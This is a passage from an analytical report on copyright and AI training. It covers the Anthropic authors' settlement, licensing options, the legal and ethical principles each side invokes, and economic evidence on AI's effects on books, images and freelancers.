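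In return, the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, including copying for training. They kept their claims over what Claude produces and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic also had to destroy its pirated copies of their books. Some objectors wanted the judge to order more, such as a licensing scheme, the deletion of models or credit for sources in Claude's answers, but she held that these requests went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it.

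No class member appealed in time, according to Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026). Law firms that the judge left out of the fee award filed two appeals, but these concern only the fees, so they have not delayed the settlement. The administrator said on the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, that it expected to send the first payments, about 70% of each award, in the week of 23 November. Anthropic had until September 2027 to pay the last $450 million, but Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that the company's stock market listing has made it due within 30 days.

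Copyright owners outside the settlement can still sue. Owners validly withdrew 1,802 books before the deadline, and about 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed new suits. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that people whose books are not on the settlement's list can also sue.

### A price for piracy or for training?

The claim headed for trial was about piracy, and Alsup had already ruled that training was fair use, so $3,000 is not the market price of a book for AI training. Under his ruling, Anthropic could train on any book on the list by buying a second-hand copy and scanning it, without paying the author anything more. Anthropic also stated that none of the pirated collections were in the training data of its commercially released models.

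Part of the money probably did pay for training, because the authors gave up the chance to appeal Alsup's ruling. But Anthropic did not get permission to use the books in future, as it normally would under a licence. In 2024, for example, HarperCollins offered some nonfiction authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 per book, split equally between author and publisher, for three years of training. That is a better guide to the price of permission, though it covers only books the buyer wanted.

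Congress also strongly influenced the settlement price. The parties negotiated in light of the minimum damages of $750 per work, which Congress had set in 1999 with internet piracy in mind. If the minimum had been $75, Anthropic would probably have paid much less for the same conduct.

### Deals, collectives, opt-outs and compulsory licences

Developers and rights holders have made many licensing deals without waiting for the courts. In its brief supporting the New York plaintiffs, the Copyright Alliance cites the Times's deal with Amazon, Getty Images' deal with the AI search company Perplexity, and Universal Music's deal with Stability AI. Most prices are secret, but press reports have valued News Corp's deal with OpenAI at up to $250 million over five years and Reddit's deal with Google at about $60 million a year.

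These large sums do not pay for much journalism. The Times spends close to $2 billion a year producing about half a million works, according to PPC Land, so the reported fee from Amazon would cover about 1% of its costs.

| Method | Who sets the price | Who is left out | Who can create it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary deal | The developer and the owner | Small owners, and developers who cannot afford licences | The parties |
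| Collective licence | An organisation of owners, sometimes under a court's supervision | Owners who have not joined | Owners, although Congress may need to protect them from antitrust claims |
| Opt-out | Nobody, unless the owner opts out and then sells a licence | Owners who do not know how to opt out, or do so too late | Usually a legislature |
| Compulsory licence | A statute, agency or tribunal | Owners who would rather refuse | A legislature |

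**Voluntary deals** suit large catalogues because the parties know what the material is worth to them and can agree on details such as links and limits on quotation. But a developer will not negotiate with a poet over one book. Deals also favour the richest developers, as EFF warned, and Bruni reports a worry that models may learn from a narrower range of writing if developers train only on what they can afford.

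Collective licences make it easier for developers to reach small owners, but the organisation granting them needs to know whom it represents. An extended collective licence, which Australian ministers have considered, gives developers the missing permissions by also covering owners the organisation doesn't represent. Writers who object must then opt out, though they may never have heard of the organisation. An extended licence needs a statute because a private group cannot license strangers' work on its own authority.

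**Opt-outs** usually come from legislatures too, but OpenAI wants Stein to recognise a limited version. Its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the publishers impliedly licensed the copies ChatGPT made when it browsed their websites. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that its browsing software would obey robots.txt, a file in which a website tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. Two lines in the file would have kept the software out. According to PPC Land, Times employees discussed the announcement within nine days, but the Times took about a year to block the software. OpenAI argues that this delay amounted to consent.

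The publishers reply that copyright is not an "opt out" system, and that they objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). OpenAI relies on *Field v. Google* (2006), in which an author knew how to keep Google from storing copies of his pages and chose not to. That precedent is a weak basis for a general rule because many small publishers do not read AI companies' announcements. OpenAI's argument also covers only browsing, and would not help it with articles it collected for training before it offered a way to refuse.

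**Compulsory licences** can cover every owner, including those nobody can find. Their main weakness is that a statute or tribunal has to set the fee before a normal market exists, and the parties will lobby over it. Congress might also have difficulty reconciling them with the Berne Convention. The treaty expressly allows compulsory licences for broadcasting and for recording music, but other exceptions to the reproduction right must not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm the author. That test will be harder to meet if licensing for AI training becomes normal.

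### Merges and the case for a strong right

Economists often recommend liability rules when there are too many owners to bargain with. The law professor Robert Merges challenged this advice for intellectual property in *Contracting into Liability Rules* (1996). He argued that when owners have a strong right to refuse permission and they deal repeatedly with the same users, the cost of individual deals gives them a reason to build an organisation that licenses their work together.

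Merges's examples include ASCAP, which American songwriters and publishers founded in 1914 because no composer could visit every restaurant and dance hall to collect a fee. A radio station can now pay one fee for ASCAP's whole catalogue without asking each songwriter. The members have in effect turned their property rights into a right to payment. Merges thought this was better than a compulsory licence because people who know the industry write the terms and can revise them, which they could not do with the piano-roll royalty.

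If Merges is right, a court can help solve the problem of scattered owners despite its limited powers. Holding that developers need permission would give the owners a reason to design a payment system themselves, so the court would not have to. There are already some signs of this. The Copyright Clearance Center added certain AI uses to its licences for businesses in 2024, and in 2025 a group of web companies launched a collective to negotiate with AI developers.

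But AI training differs from music in ways that weaken the argument. ASCAP's members were mostly professionals who expected to earn money from performances for the rest of their careers. The owners of training data also include people who once wrote a product review or a blog post, and a few cents a year would not persuade many of them to join a similar organisation. Large publishers can make their own deals and may not want to share an organisation with everyone else.

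ASCAP also became so powerful that the Justice Department sued it under antitrust law, which is why federal judges have supervised its fees since 1950. An AI licensing collective that represented most of the world's publishers would probably need similar supervision, and developers would have to wait while it grew.

### Can a market prove the right behind it?

Licensing deals also serve in court as evidence against fair use. The Copyright Alliance argues in its brief that "robust licensing markets for AI training exist", so a developer that copies without paying harms those markets. Chhabria objected in *Kadrey* that this kind of reasoning is circular, because it assumes the developer needed a licence.

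Actual licensing deals do not fully solve the circularity problem, because developers may buy licences just to avoid the risk of losing in court. Suppose a developer thinks it has an 80% chance of winning on fair use, but would owe $1 billion if it lost. It could sensibly pay up to $200 million for a licence it probably does not need. If other developers do the same, a judge in a later case will see a market worth hundreds of millions of dollars. *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law*, a 2007 paper by the law professor James Gibson, describes how cautious companies buy unnecessary licences, which courts then treat as proof that the right exists. High statutory damages worsen the problem by increasing what a cautious company will pay.

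The objection can go too far, though. If courts ignored every lost fee, they would also have to ignore a novelist's loss when someone films her book without permission, since she too loses a fee only because the law gives her the film rights. Bruni warns against both using circular reasoning to count speculative markets and dismissing emerging ones too readily on the ground that a transformative use needs no licence.

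One way to distinguish real markets from defensive ones is to look at what the developer bought. As the Justice Department pointed out, publishers could still charge for access to paywalled articles if training were free. But a developer that paid for text it could already download lawfully was probably buying protection from a lawsuit. Many contracts include both access and protection, and because the terms are secret, only the parties and perhaps the judge can tell how much of the price was for each.

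The Second Circuit's decision in *Texaco* lets Stein count fees in established or likely markets, but in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006) the same court refused to count fees for a transformative use, even though some publishers had paid them. The licensing deals may therefore matter little if Stein finds training highly transformative, but if he doesn't, they could help the publishers a great deal, as similar evidence helped Thomson Reuters against Ross.

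Congress can avoid the circular reasoning because it can create a right without first finding that one exists. When it made cable companies pay programme owners in 1976, it did not have to show that the companies already owed a fee.

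## What principles should decide between developers and rights holders?

Congress could make developers pay for training without finding that they already owe anything, but it would still need a reason to favour authors over developers. Judges need one too, because the law gives the four fair use factors no fixed weights. Both sides appeal to at least seven principles.

Most of these principles lead to similar conclusions about verbatim output: an AI product should not give readers long passages of a protected work without permission. Their conclusions about training differ much more.

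| Principle | Training | Verbatim output | Decider it favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total welfare | Free if it creates more value than it destroys and licences cost too much to arrange | Stop it where it replaces sales | Mostly legislatures |
| Progress | Whichever rule produces and spreads more knowledge | Allow useful quotation, stop substitutes | Congress, with courts filling in details |
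| Reward for labour | Ask or pay | Ask first | Legislatures |
| Settled expectations | Depends on what authors could expect | Ask first | Courts for past copying, legislatures for new rules |
| Fair shares | Allow it, but pay | Pay or stop | Legislatures |
| Free expression | Free | Short quotations only | Courts |
| Equal treatment of people and machines | Free after lawful access | Ask first | Courts |

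### Welfare and progress

Under the welfare principle, the law should choose the rule that creates the most total value. Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap, this choice would hardly affect the total, because the parties would trade the right to whoever valued it most. When bargaining is expensive, many economists would give the right to that party from the start. Suppose again that a developer gains $10 from each of a million articles. The developer should have the right if each owner would lose $4, but the owners should have it if each would lose $14.

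In practice, owners' losses differ. Suppose 900,000 owners would lose $4 each and the other 100,000 would lose $14 each. Letting developers train on every article for free creates $5 million of net value, but excluding the articles of the 100,000 owners with larger losses would raise this to $5.4 million. A legislature could try to exempt whole categories of work that are likely to suffer large losses. A court could sort owners case by case, but a lawsuit costs far more than the $14 an owner would lose.

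The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group, bases its case for copyright on welfare. Its *UK Copyright and AI Consultation* (2025) describes creative works as a public good that authors would produce too little of if anyone could copy it freely. But ICLE also thinks that licensing each work individually would be too unwieldy for AI training, and that even collective licensing faces significant hurdles. The welfare principle therefore supports copyright in general but doesn't show that copyright should cover training.

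A serious objection is that the total does not show who receives it. In the example with mixed losses, free training gives the developer $10 million and costs the owners $5 million. The government could tax the developer and compensate the owners, but the principle does not require it to. The figures are also invented, and nobody has reliable real ones for millions of owners.

Copyright's constitutional purpose is narrower than increasing welfare. The U.S. Department of Justice told Judge Stein that, according to the Supreme Court, copyright's primary objective "is not to reward the labor of authors" but to promote progress. Payment to authors is a means to that end, and the public is the main beneficiary. The Department relied both on this kind of progress and on broader benefits, such as AI that helps intelligence officers analyse information. Such AI may increase welfare, but it is not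 obviously the kind of progress that copyright exists to promote.

"Progress" is also ambiguous. Developers point to new tools and what people create with them, while rights holders point to a continuing supply of human work. Bruni wants judges to state which meaning they are using. Bruni connects the constitutional clause with the spread of knowledge, which AI could increase in the short term and reduce later if fewer people can afford to write. The Constitution lets Congress choose a policy on this, and Congress left part of the choice to judges through fair use.

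### Labour, expectations and fair shares

Many authors object to AI training because they did the work and somebody else is making money from it. The classic version of this argument comes from John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke argued that someone who works on a thing nobody owns, for instance by clearing a field, comes to own it, as long as "enough, and as good" is left for others.

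Locke's proviso, that property must leave enough and as good for others, allows a strong right against verbatim copying but no right over style. A novelist makes a book out of words and plots that anyone may use. An exclusive right to print the book leaves other writers all the same words and plots, while a right to stop them from writing in her genre would leave them fewer.

Both sides can use Locke's argument in disputes over training. A developer can say that it also worked on a common stock of text. You On AI Field Guide's *Locke's Proviso* argues that the developer must then show that the people who wrote the text still have enough and as good. But Locke's argument is about unowned things, so it applies to the developer only if nobody owned the text, or at least the patterns in it, which is what the two sides disagree about.

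Labour is also a poor measure of how much someone should own. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether a person who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or just wastes the juice. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about telephone listings, the Supreme Court held that hard work alone does not earn copyright protection. Authors who think they deserve payment for labour that copyright does not protect need to persuade Congress.

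A more modest argument, from settled expectations, is that authors should keep what they could reasonably count on when they published. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the plaintiffs alleged that none of them had licensed a book for AI training or been asked to. They could hardly have relied on income from such licences when they wrote, which favours developers. But they could also reasonably have expected that no company would copy their entire books without asking, and that expectation supports the rights holders' claim.

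Judge Alsup wrote that copyright owners "cannot rightly expect to control" fair uses, as Bruni notes. On that view, a judge has to decide whether training is fair use before deciding what owners could rightly expect, so those expectations cannot help the judge decide whether training is fair use.

Some publishers now state their expectations. *Why training AI can't be IP theft* (giovanh, 2025) quotes a notice in which Penguin Random House reserves a book from the EU's text and data mining exception. The head of the Society of Authors welcomed such notices for explaining "what cannot be done without rights-holder consent". The notice can have legal effect in the EU because a statute lets owners reserve their rights, but elsewhere a publisher does not acquire a right just by announcing it. Developers have expectations too, since they invested heavily after *Google Books*. A statute that applied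 only to future training would disappoint both sides less than a court ruling on past copying.

Even an author who has lost nothing might deserve a share of the gains. Bruni calls her version of this argument "value extraction". Income from a successful book normally helps its author and publisher pay for the next one. When a model learns from the book, much of the resulting income may go to the developer instead, and purely machine-made output has no copyright from which a new author could earn money. Her argument would apply even if no reader had bought an AI novel in place of a human one.

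Some evidence suggests that authors' work contributes to the commercial value of AI writing. Bruni describes an experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), who asked trained writers and AI models to imitate well-known authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human passages when the models were given only a prompt. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works, both experts and ordinary readers preferred the AI's passages. This supports payment for that kind of fine-tuning, but it does not show how much one book among millions contributes to a general chatbot.

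The shares could be tiny. If a developer paid 2% of its $10 billion annual revenue to the owners of 10 million works, each work would earn $20 a year. EFF adds that publishers have much more bargaining power than creators, so a new right for creators may mostly enrich publishers. Bruni accepts that intermediaries often capture the benefits of copyright and that culture has always depended partly on unpaid borrowing.

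Fairness is therefore a better argument for giving rights holders some payment than for letting them refuse to have their work used in training. Senftleben's *Removing Copyright Obstacles to AI Training While Ensuring Author Remuneration* weighs payment for authors against society's interest in unbiased, high-quality AI. A legislature could serve both aims by letting developers train without permission and charging them a levy. It might prefer to do this outside copyright, because stretching copyright to satisfy every demand for consent, credit and payment could harm society, as *ARTificial* warns.

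### Reading and learning, by people and machines

People who use AI to write or draw are expressing themselves, and a rule that makes training expensive may limit their tools. EFF's *Don't Rewrite Copyright Over AI Hype* (2026) gives examples such as Nettrice Gaskins, who used AI to make a portrait of the novelist Octavia Butler that hung in San Francisco's airport. This argument favours letting developers train without paying and letting courts decide, because courts can protect constitutional rights even against Congress. It does little to justify a product that repeats someone else's article. When the Supreme Court upheld the longer copyright term in 2003, it wrote that free speech protection is weaker for "the right to make other people's speeches".

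One reply is that property rules often limit speech without violating the First Amendment. For example, a protester has no right to take someone else's printing press to publish her views. Chiang, in *Rehabilitating the Property Theory of Copyright's First Amendment Exemption*, argues that copyright is property and that private property is generally exempt from First Amendment scrutiny. Even if he is right, someone still has to decide whether an author's property includes control over AI training on her work.

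Some argue for treating computers and people equally. In *The New York Times versus OpenAI and Microsoft*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2024) wrote that people are allowed to read articles online, learn from them and write new ones, and that he would like computers to be allowed to do the same. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and President Trump have made similar comparisons.

But people usually pay for what they learn from. Brauneis (2024) points out in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* that no rule lets a student copy any book she likes because she hopes to become a novelist. She buys it, borrows a copy that a library bought, or reads something that advertisers paid for. Equal treatment would therefore not excuse downloading a pirate library, but it would fit Alsup's ruling quite well, since he allowed training on purchased books.

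Training a model also differs from reading a novel because it requires the developer to make copies. Bruni compares this to *Capitol Records v. ReDigi* (2018), in which the Second Circuit refused to treat the resale of a music file like the resale of a used record, because sending the file made a new copy. The comparison is useful but incomplete, since people also make temporary copies when they read on a screen.

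Scale is the best reply to the analogy between AI training and human reading. Someone who reads 50 books a year for 60 years will finish 3,000. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million, including some duplicates, which is over 2,000 times as many. Brauneis argues that copyright could leave reading free because people read slowly, forget most of the words and write few books of their own. That freedom may no longer make sense once a machine removes those limits.

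The scale of AI training means that a judge must check whether the reasons for letting people learn freely still apply before letting companies train freely. But scale does not prove that training is harmful. Google copied even more books for its search engine and still won in court, and a larger training set can also bring larger benefits. The analogy with human learning would not excuse verbatim output either, because a person who memorised a novel and sold typed copies would also be infringing.

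### Who had the right to begin with?

Much of this disagreement depends on a baseline, meaning the allocation of rights from which each side measures gains and losses.

| | If authors already controlled training | If they never did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free training | Takes something from authors | Leaves authors with the rights they had |
| A required fee | Pays authors what developers owe them | Transfers money from developers to authors |
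| Who must justify a change | Developers | Authors |

This is why one side can call free training piracy while the Justice Department calls licence fees subsidies. The choice also settles most of the argument about expectations and determines whether the developer, in Locke's terms, was working on something unowned. The welfare and progress principles depend on it less, because they compare the results of possible rules.

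Those who would start from existing rights can point out that training involves reproduction, which section 106 covers, and that the developer has to prove fair use. A practical reason to put the burden on developers is that they know what they copied and what they plan to sell, while an author may not know that her book is in the dataset.

The burden was lighter in *Kadrey* than this suggests. As Bruni notes, Chhabria accepted that Meta had not ruled out future harm to the authors' market, but he decided the point for Meta because the authors offered no evidence to counter Meta's. A developer has to support its defence, but it does not have to disprove every possible future injury.

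A heavier burden could stop useful inventions, because nobody can prove a technology's benefits before building it. Brauneis, who generally opposes treating commercial training as fair use, has some sympathy for copying that only tests whether a machine learning technique works. Investors probably wouldn't pay for millions of licences before seeing a result.

Existing rights also result from earlier political choices. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) notes that the first American copyrights lasted 14 years, while current ones last for the author's life plus 70 years. Treating current law as the default favours whoever most recently persuaded Congress to change it.

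On the opposite view, copyright never covered training. Section 107 states that a fair use "is not an infringement", so fair use can be read as a limit on copyright as well as an excuse for violating it. EFF says that "rightsholders don't have the right to control fair uses". That is correct, but it helps developers only if training is a fair use.

Several scholars have tried to show this by calling training a "non-expressive" use, which extracts patterns from a work without communicating its expression to anyone. Brauneis replies that "expression" has three meanings in this argument:

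- **The author's choice and arrangement of words.** A model learns from this, so training is an expressive use.
- **Expression similar enough to infringe.** Training usually delivers none to the public, but neither does a person who studies a novel and writes something different. This definition would excuse nearly all human learning as well.
- **What a reader feels.** A computer presumably enjoys nothing, so only this meaning separates machines from people. Brauneis thinks it should not matter, because copyright protects works that teach as well as works that entertain.

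His reply weakens the claim that training is obviously outside copyright, but it does not show that training is unfair, because a use can involve expression and still be transformative.

The baseline for verbatim output is fairly clear, because authors have long controlled substantial copies of their words. A developer that wants an exception should have to justify it. Neither side had a settled right over training when ChatGPT appeared. Authors had a broad right over copying and developers had favourable precedents on new technologies, but no court had decided how the two fitted together. Judges must still apply the statute's burden of proof, but lawmakers have no good reason to treat either side's preferred baseline as settled law.

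### Applying a right or moving money

People tend to want courts to enforce existing rights and legislatures to redistribute wealth. A judge can order the return of a stolen bicycle without voters' approval, but taxing cyclists to pay for buses is a political choice. Authors and developers can therefore each make their case sound suitable for a court by assuming their own view of what rights already exist. Authors ask a judge to enforce their right to stop copying, while developers ask the judge not to create a new right to control learning.

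The distinction can be hard to draw in cases of market dilution. Suppose a developer trains a model only on licensed novels and books whose copyrights have expired. People use it to write thousands of romances, and a novelist loses half her readers. She has no copyright claim, because the developer never copied her work. Now suppose another developer's model causes the same loss, but that developer copied a million novels without permission, including hers. Under the dilution theory, the loss now counts against fair use, although leaving out her book would probably not have reduced it. Counting the loss looks more like redistribution than protection of her book.

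Existing law offers a good defense of the theory. The fourth fair use factor concerns the effect of "the use" on the work's market, and the statute does not say that only a similar copy can cause that effect. The Supreme Court has also told judges to consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. The right comparison may therefore be with a model trained on no unlicensed novels. If that model wrote much worse romances, the unlicensed copying would have caused part of the novelist's loss. If it wrote equally good ones, her loss would come from competition with cheap AI writing, whether or not the model had been trained on unlicensed novels.

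The theory would count only against someone who had already copied protected works and needed a defence. A person who wrote a rival romance without copying would still owe nothing. Opponents sometimes overstate the theory's reach, as EFF does when it warns that publishers would gain "unchecked veto power over any expression that might conceivably compete". R Street Institute is right that competition is not infringement, but the harder question is whether competition can defeat a defence for copying that would otherwise infringe.

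Courts could handle a narrow form of dilution. If a company fine-tuned a model on one novelist's books and sold it as a way to produce similar books, a judge could look at what the company copied, how it advertised the product and what happened to her sales. Dilution from the overall volume of AI writing is much harder to assess, partly because the judge has to know which outputs to count. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that the judge in the music publishers' case against Anthropic called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" at a recent hearing and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue.

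A legislature is better placed than a court to decide who should pay for harm from the general flood of AI-generated works. Mass Law Blog suggests that collective or compulsory licences may suit such broad harms better than individual fair use rulings, if the law should address them at all. But a new dilution right might face constitutional problems even if Congress created it. Lee argues in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Dilution Based on Wholly Non-Infringing Expression Is Unconstitutional* (2026) that the Constitution lets Congress protect only authors' own writings, and that penalising AI-assisted works which copy nothing protected would violate the First Amendment. If courts agreed with him, Congress could probably still help writers through a general tax on AI companies, because the tax would not depend on whether AI-generated novels competed with human ones.

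## Does stronger copyright or freer copying do more for innovation and creation?

Copyright can increase the supply of new work by helping creators earn money from it, but it can also reduce that supply by making existing work more expensive to use. Economists have found evidence of both effects, mostly from older technologies and markets, because generative AI is new and no country has yet charged developers a general fee for training.

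### When copying became safer or cheaper

In 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that kept customers' recordings on its own servers instead of in their homes. Film and television companies sued and won, but the Second Circuit reversed that ruling in August 2008. The reversal made copyright suits less of a threat to American companies that stored customers' files online. It had no force in Europe, so Lerner and Rafert (2015), in *Lost in the Clouds*, compared venture capital investment in American and European cloud computing companies before and after the reversal. They estimated that the reversal, together with French and German rulings that went the other way, brought American cloud companies an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion in investment over two and a half years.

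Lerner's *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies*, a 2011 version of the study, gives less impressive raw figures. After the ruling, average quarterly investment rose from $131 million to $184.7 million in the United States (41%) and from $7 million to $8.9 million in the EU (27%). Over ten quarters, the American increase comes to about $540 million, which is less than the lowest estimate of the ruling's effect. The estimates are higher probably because Lerner mainly analysed cloud companies' share of all venture investment. Total venture investment shrank in the financial crisis, so he was in effect also counting money that cloud companies would otherwise have lost. The European comparison is fragile too, since one or two large deals could change the growth rate of such a small market.

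CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, commissioned the 2011 study and helped to fund the 2015 paper, which is a reason to check the result. European rulings provide a partial check. In 2008, for example, a Paris court ruled against Wizzgo, an online video recorder, which then closed. Lerner and Rafert found that investment in French and German cloud companies fell relative to the rest of the EU after such rulings.

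Investors told Lerner and Rafert that start-ups could not protect themselves by buying licences because the transaction costs were prohibitive. Small AI developers may well face the same problem. The largest have raised huge sums while nearly a hundred copyright suits were pending, so fear of liability has evidently not kept investors away from them. Lerner and Rafert acknowledge that they cannot say whether society was better off, partly because they did not measure what happened to new creative works.

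*Is Europe Falling Behind in Data Mining?* (Handke, Guibault and Vallbé, 2015) examines an activity much closer to AI training. It counts academic articles on data mining from 42 countries between 1992 and 2014. An average of 0.54 articles per thousand were about data mining where researchers needed the copyright owner's consent to mine, compared with 1.64 where the law probably let them mine without it.

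Copyright may not explain much of that large difference. The permissive group included the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, which are strong in computing for other reasons. Only six annual observations came from countries whose law definitely allowed mining, five from Japan and one from Britain, and they averaged just 0.60. The researchers suggest that these laws were too new to have had their full effect. Copyright Evidence's *Handke et al. (2021)*, a summary of the published version, reports a more persuasive result. Among countries that required consent, those with a stronger rule of law had less data mining research, as one would expect if researchers there were obeying a restrictive law.

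The best evidence on the value of cheaper access comes from the Second World War. In 1942 the US government seized German-owned copyrights and let American publishers reprint German science books. Biasi and Moser (2018), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, studied 334 of these books in chemistry and mathematics, whose prices fell by 25% on average. They compared citations by authors writing in English with citations by authors writing in other languages, who did not benefit directly. They also used Swiss books as a control, whose copyrights the government could not seize because Switzerland was neutral. English-language citations to the reprinted books rose by 67%. Scientists rarely cited most of these books, so this was an increase of only 0.202 citations per book per year, according to the American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021).

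The reprints also reached new readers. By 1956 both rich and poor libraries had copies of them, while the Swiss books were still concentrated at Yale and Chicago. Citations increased most near libraries that had received the reprints. The effect was larger in mathematics than in chemistry, presumably because mathematicians need little besides books and paper, while chemists also need laboratories.

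The wartime programme was closer to a compulsory licence than to the free training that developers sometimes use findings like these to support. American publishers bid for permission to reprint, and one of them paid many thousands of dollars in royalties, which the government held for the original owners. The books, on average only five years old, had also already been written, so cheaper reprints could not discourage their authors from writing them.

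Evidence on the creation of new works favours copyright, up to a point. Biasi and Moser cite research by Michela Giorcelli and Moser on Italy, where Napoleon's conquests brought copyright to some states before others. Basic copyright increased both the number and the quality of new operas, but extending its term did not. A legislature that accepted both studies might make developers pay to train on recent works and let them train on older ones without paying.

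### Harm from copies

Copying can harm authors by replacing sales. *Digitization and the Market for Physical Works* (Nagaraj and Reimers, 2023) cites a review which concluded that nearly all studies of file sharing found a substantial fall in sales.

Their own study of Google's book scanning found the opposite. Harvard's library let Google scan its out-of-copyright books, and anyone could then read them free online. The work took more than five years and went roughly shelf by shelf, so Nagaraj and Reimers could compare books Google had scanned with similar ones it had not. Scanning raised sales of printed copies by 4.8% and the chance that a book would sell at least one copy by 7.7 percentage points. People were apparently finding forgotten books through the search engine and buying them. About half of the increase came from new printed editions, mostly by independent publishers, who could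 reprint these books without a licence.

Only less popular books gained. This is unfavorable to developers, because models mostly memorize famous texts. A novel like *Harry Potter* has little to gain from being discovered in a chatbot, though a forgotten book might gain something, but only if the chatbot named it. For now, the harm from verbatim output is probably small either way, since the chat logs in the New York cases contain so little of it.

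### Harm from competition

AI can also draw readers away from an author without copying any of the author's sentences. The most detailed evidence on this comes from e-books sold on Amazon. Monthly releases rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*.

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, ran AI detection software on more than 50,000 books from a sample of 330,000. They found almost no AI text in books from 2022, but during 2025 the share of new books containing it passed 60%. They used the number of ratings as a measure of readership, and books containing AI text received about 61% fewer ratings than human-written books in the same category and month.

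A few AI books were good enough to find an audience. In the May 2026 version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books increased consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by 0.4% in 2023 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 figure ranged from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how readily readers would swap one book for another. A later revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, describes the gain only as modest.

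Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were already publishing before ChatGPT's release put out more books afterwards, and that readers' use of human-written books stayed about the same. This counts against the prediction that AI novels would quickly drive human authors out of the market. But they measured releases and ratings, not income. An author might publish more because each book earns less, and a stable average could hide losses among first-time novelists, the group Judge Chhabria worried about. The readership gap between AI and human books also narrowed every year, so competition may get tougher.

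Illustrators have fared worse. *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, a 2025 study by Goldberg and Lam, found that AI images on a large stock image marketplace crowded out images made without AI, although buyers got better quality and more variety. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a Japanese site where many artists draw existing characters such as Pokémon. Artists whose usual characters attracted more AI images reduced their uploads more and tried drawing a wider range of characters.

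Early studies of freelancers also found losses. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that after ChatGPT's release, Upwork freelancers in the most exposed occupations lost about 2% of their monthly jobs and 5% of their monthly earnings. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that on another platform, posts for jobs that AI could easily do, such as writing, fell by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive jobs within eight months of the release. Both studies cover only the first months after the release, when models were much weaker than those now on sale.

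News publishers depend on people clicking through to their sites. The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary above its search results, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. Fewer clicks usually mean less advertising revenue, but Pew did not measure revenue. People may also see summaries more often for questions that need no further reading, so the summaries may not explain the whole difference in clicks.

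These figures measure what happened when AI arrived, not the harm from unlicensed training. Much of it might have happened even if developers had paid for every work. A licence would not restore the commissions an illustrator loses to an image generator, though she might receive part of the fee.

One study, by Peukert and colleagues, does isolate the effect of AI training. It examines Unsplash, a site where photographers share pictures for anyone to use for free. In 2020 the site released 25,000 photographs for training AI. According to Reimers and Waldfogel's summary, creators who learned that their work was being used for this purpose reduced their output. They were already giving their pictures away, so lost income can hardly explain their reaction. Some people apparently object to training itself, and a fee might not persuade them to resume contributing.

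### A model of the choice

In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, examines when copyright over AI training does more good than harm. He separates small models, whose developers can negotiate with content owners, from large ones, whose developers cannot. For small models, he finds that copyright works better than no copyright because the parties can agree on a licence. For large models, the answer depends on how much training harms creators and how much their content improves the model.

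An example with invented figures and much simpler arithmetic than Gans's shows why. Suppose 1,000 freelancers each consider writing an article.

1. Writing an article takes $50 worth of time. Readers pay $60 for it and would have paid up to $90, so each article creates $40 of value.
2. Training on the article creates another $20 of value for the developer and its users.
3. Negotiating licences is impossible, so if writers may refuse, nobody trains.
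4. If the developer does train, competition from AI costs 800 of the writers $4 each and the other 200 writers $14 each. Readers keep this money, so it does not change the total directly.

Under free training, the 800 writers earn $56 and keep writing. The other 200 would earn $46, which is less than the cost of their time, so they stop. Readers and the developer lose those articles. The table gives the total value under four rules, both for this case and for articles worth only $5 for training.

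| Rule | Training worth $20 per article | Training worth $5 per article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writers may refuse | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Free training | $48,000 | $36,000 |
| A court excuses training only where the writer would carry on | $56,000 | $44,000 |
| The developer trains on everything and pays the 200 writers $4 each | $60,000 | $45,000 |

Free training does better than a right to refuse in the first column and worse in the second. It would do worse in the first column too if training on an article were worth less than $10, or if too many writers stopped writing. When training is worth $20 per article, that happens once more than a third of them stop.

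The third rule resembles fair use. Gans shows that a mechanism for deciding after the fact can do better than full copyright or none. In the example, the third rule is worth $8,000 more than free training, or $8 per article, so its advantage disappears if sorting the writers costs more than $8 each. At the usual cost of a lawsuit, the mechanism would work only if a court could decide for large groups at once and writers could predict the decision before they started writing.

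The fourth rule does best because everyone writes and the developer can use everything. If a statute sets the fee, the parties don't have to negotiate, but whoever sets the fee has to know roughly how much each kind of writer loses.

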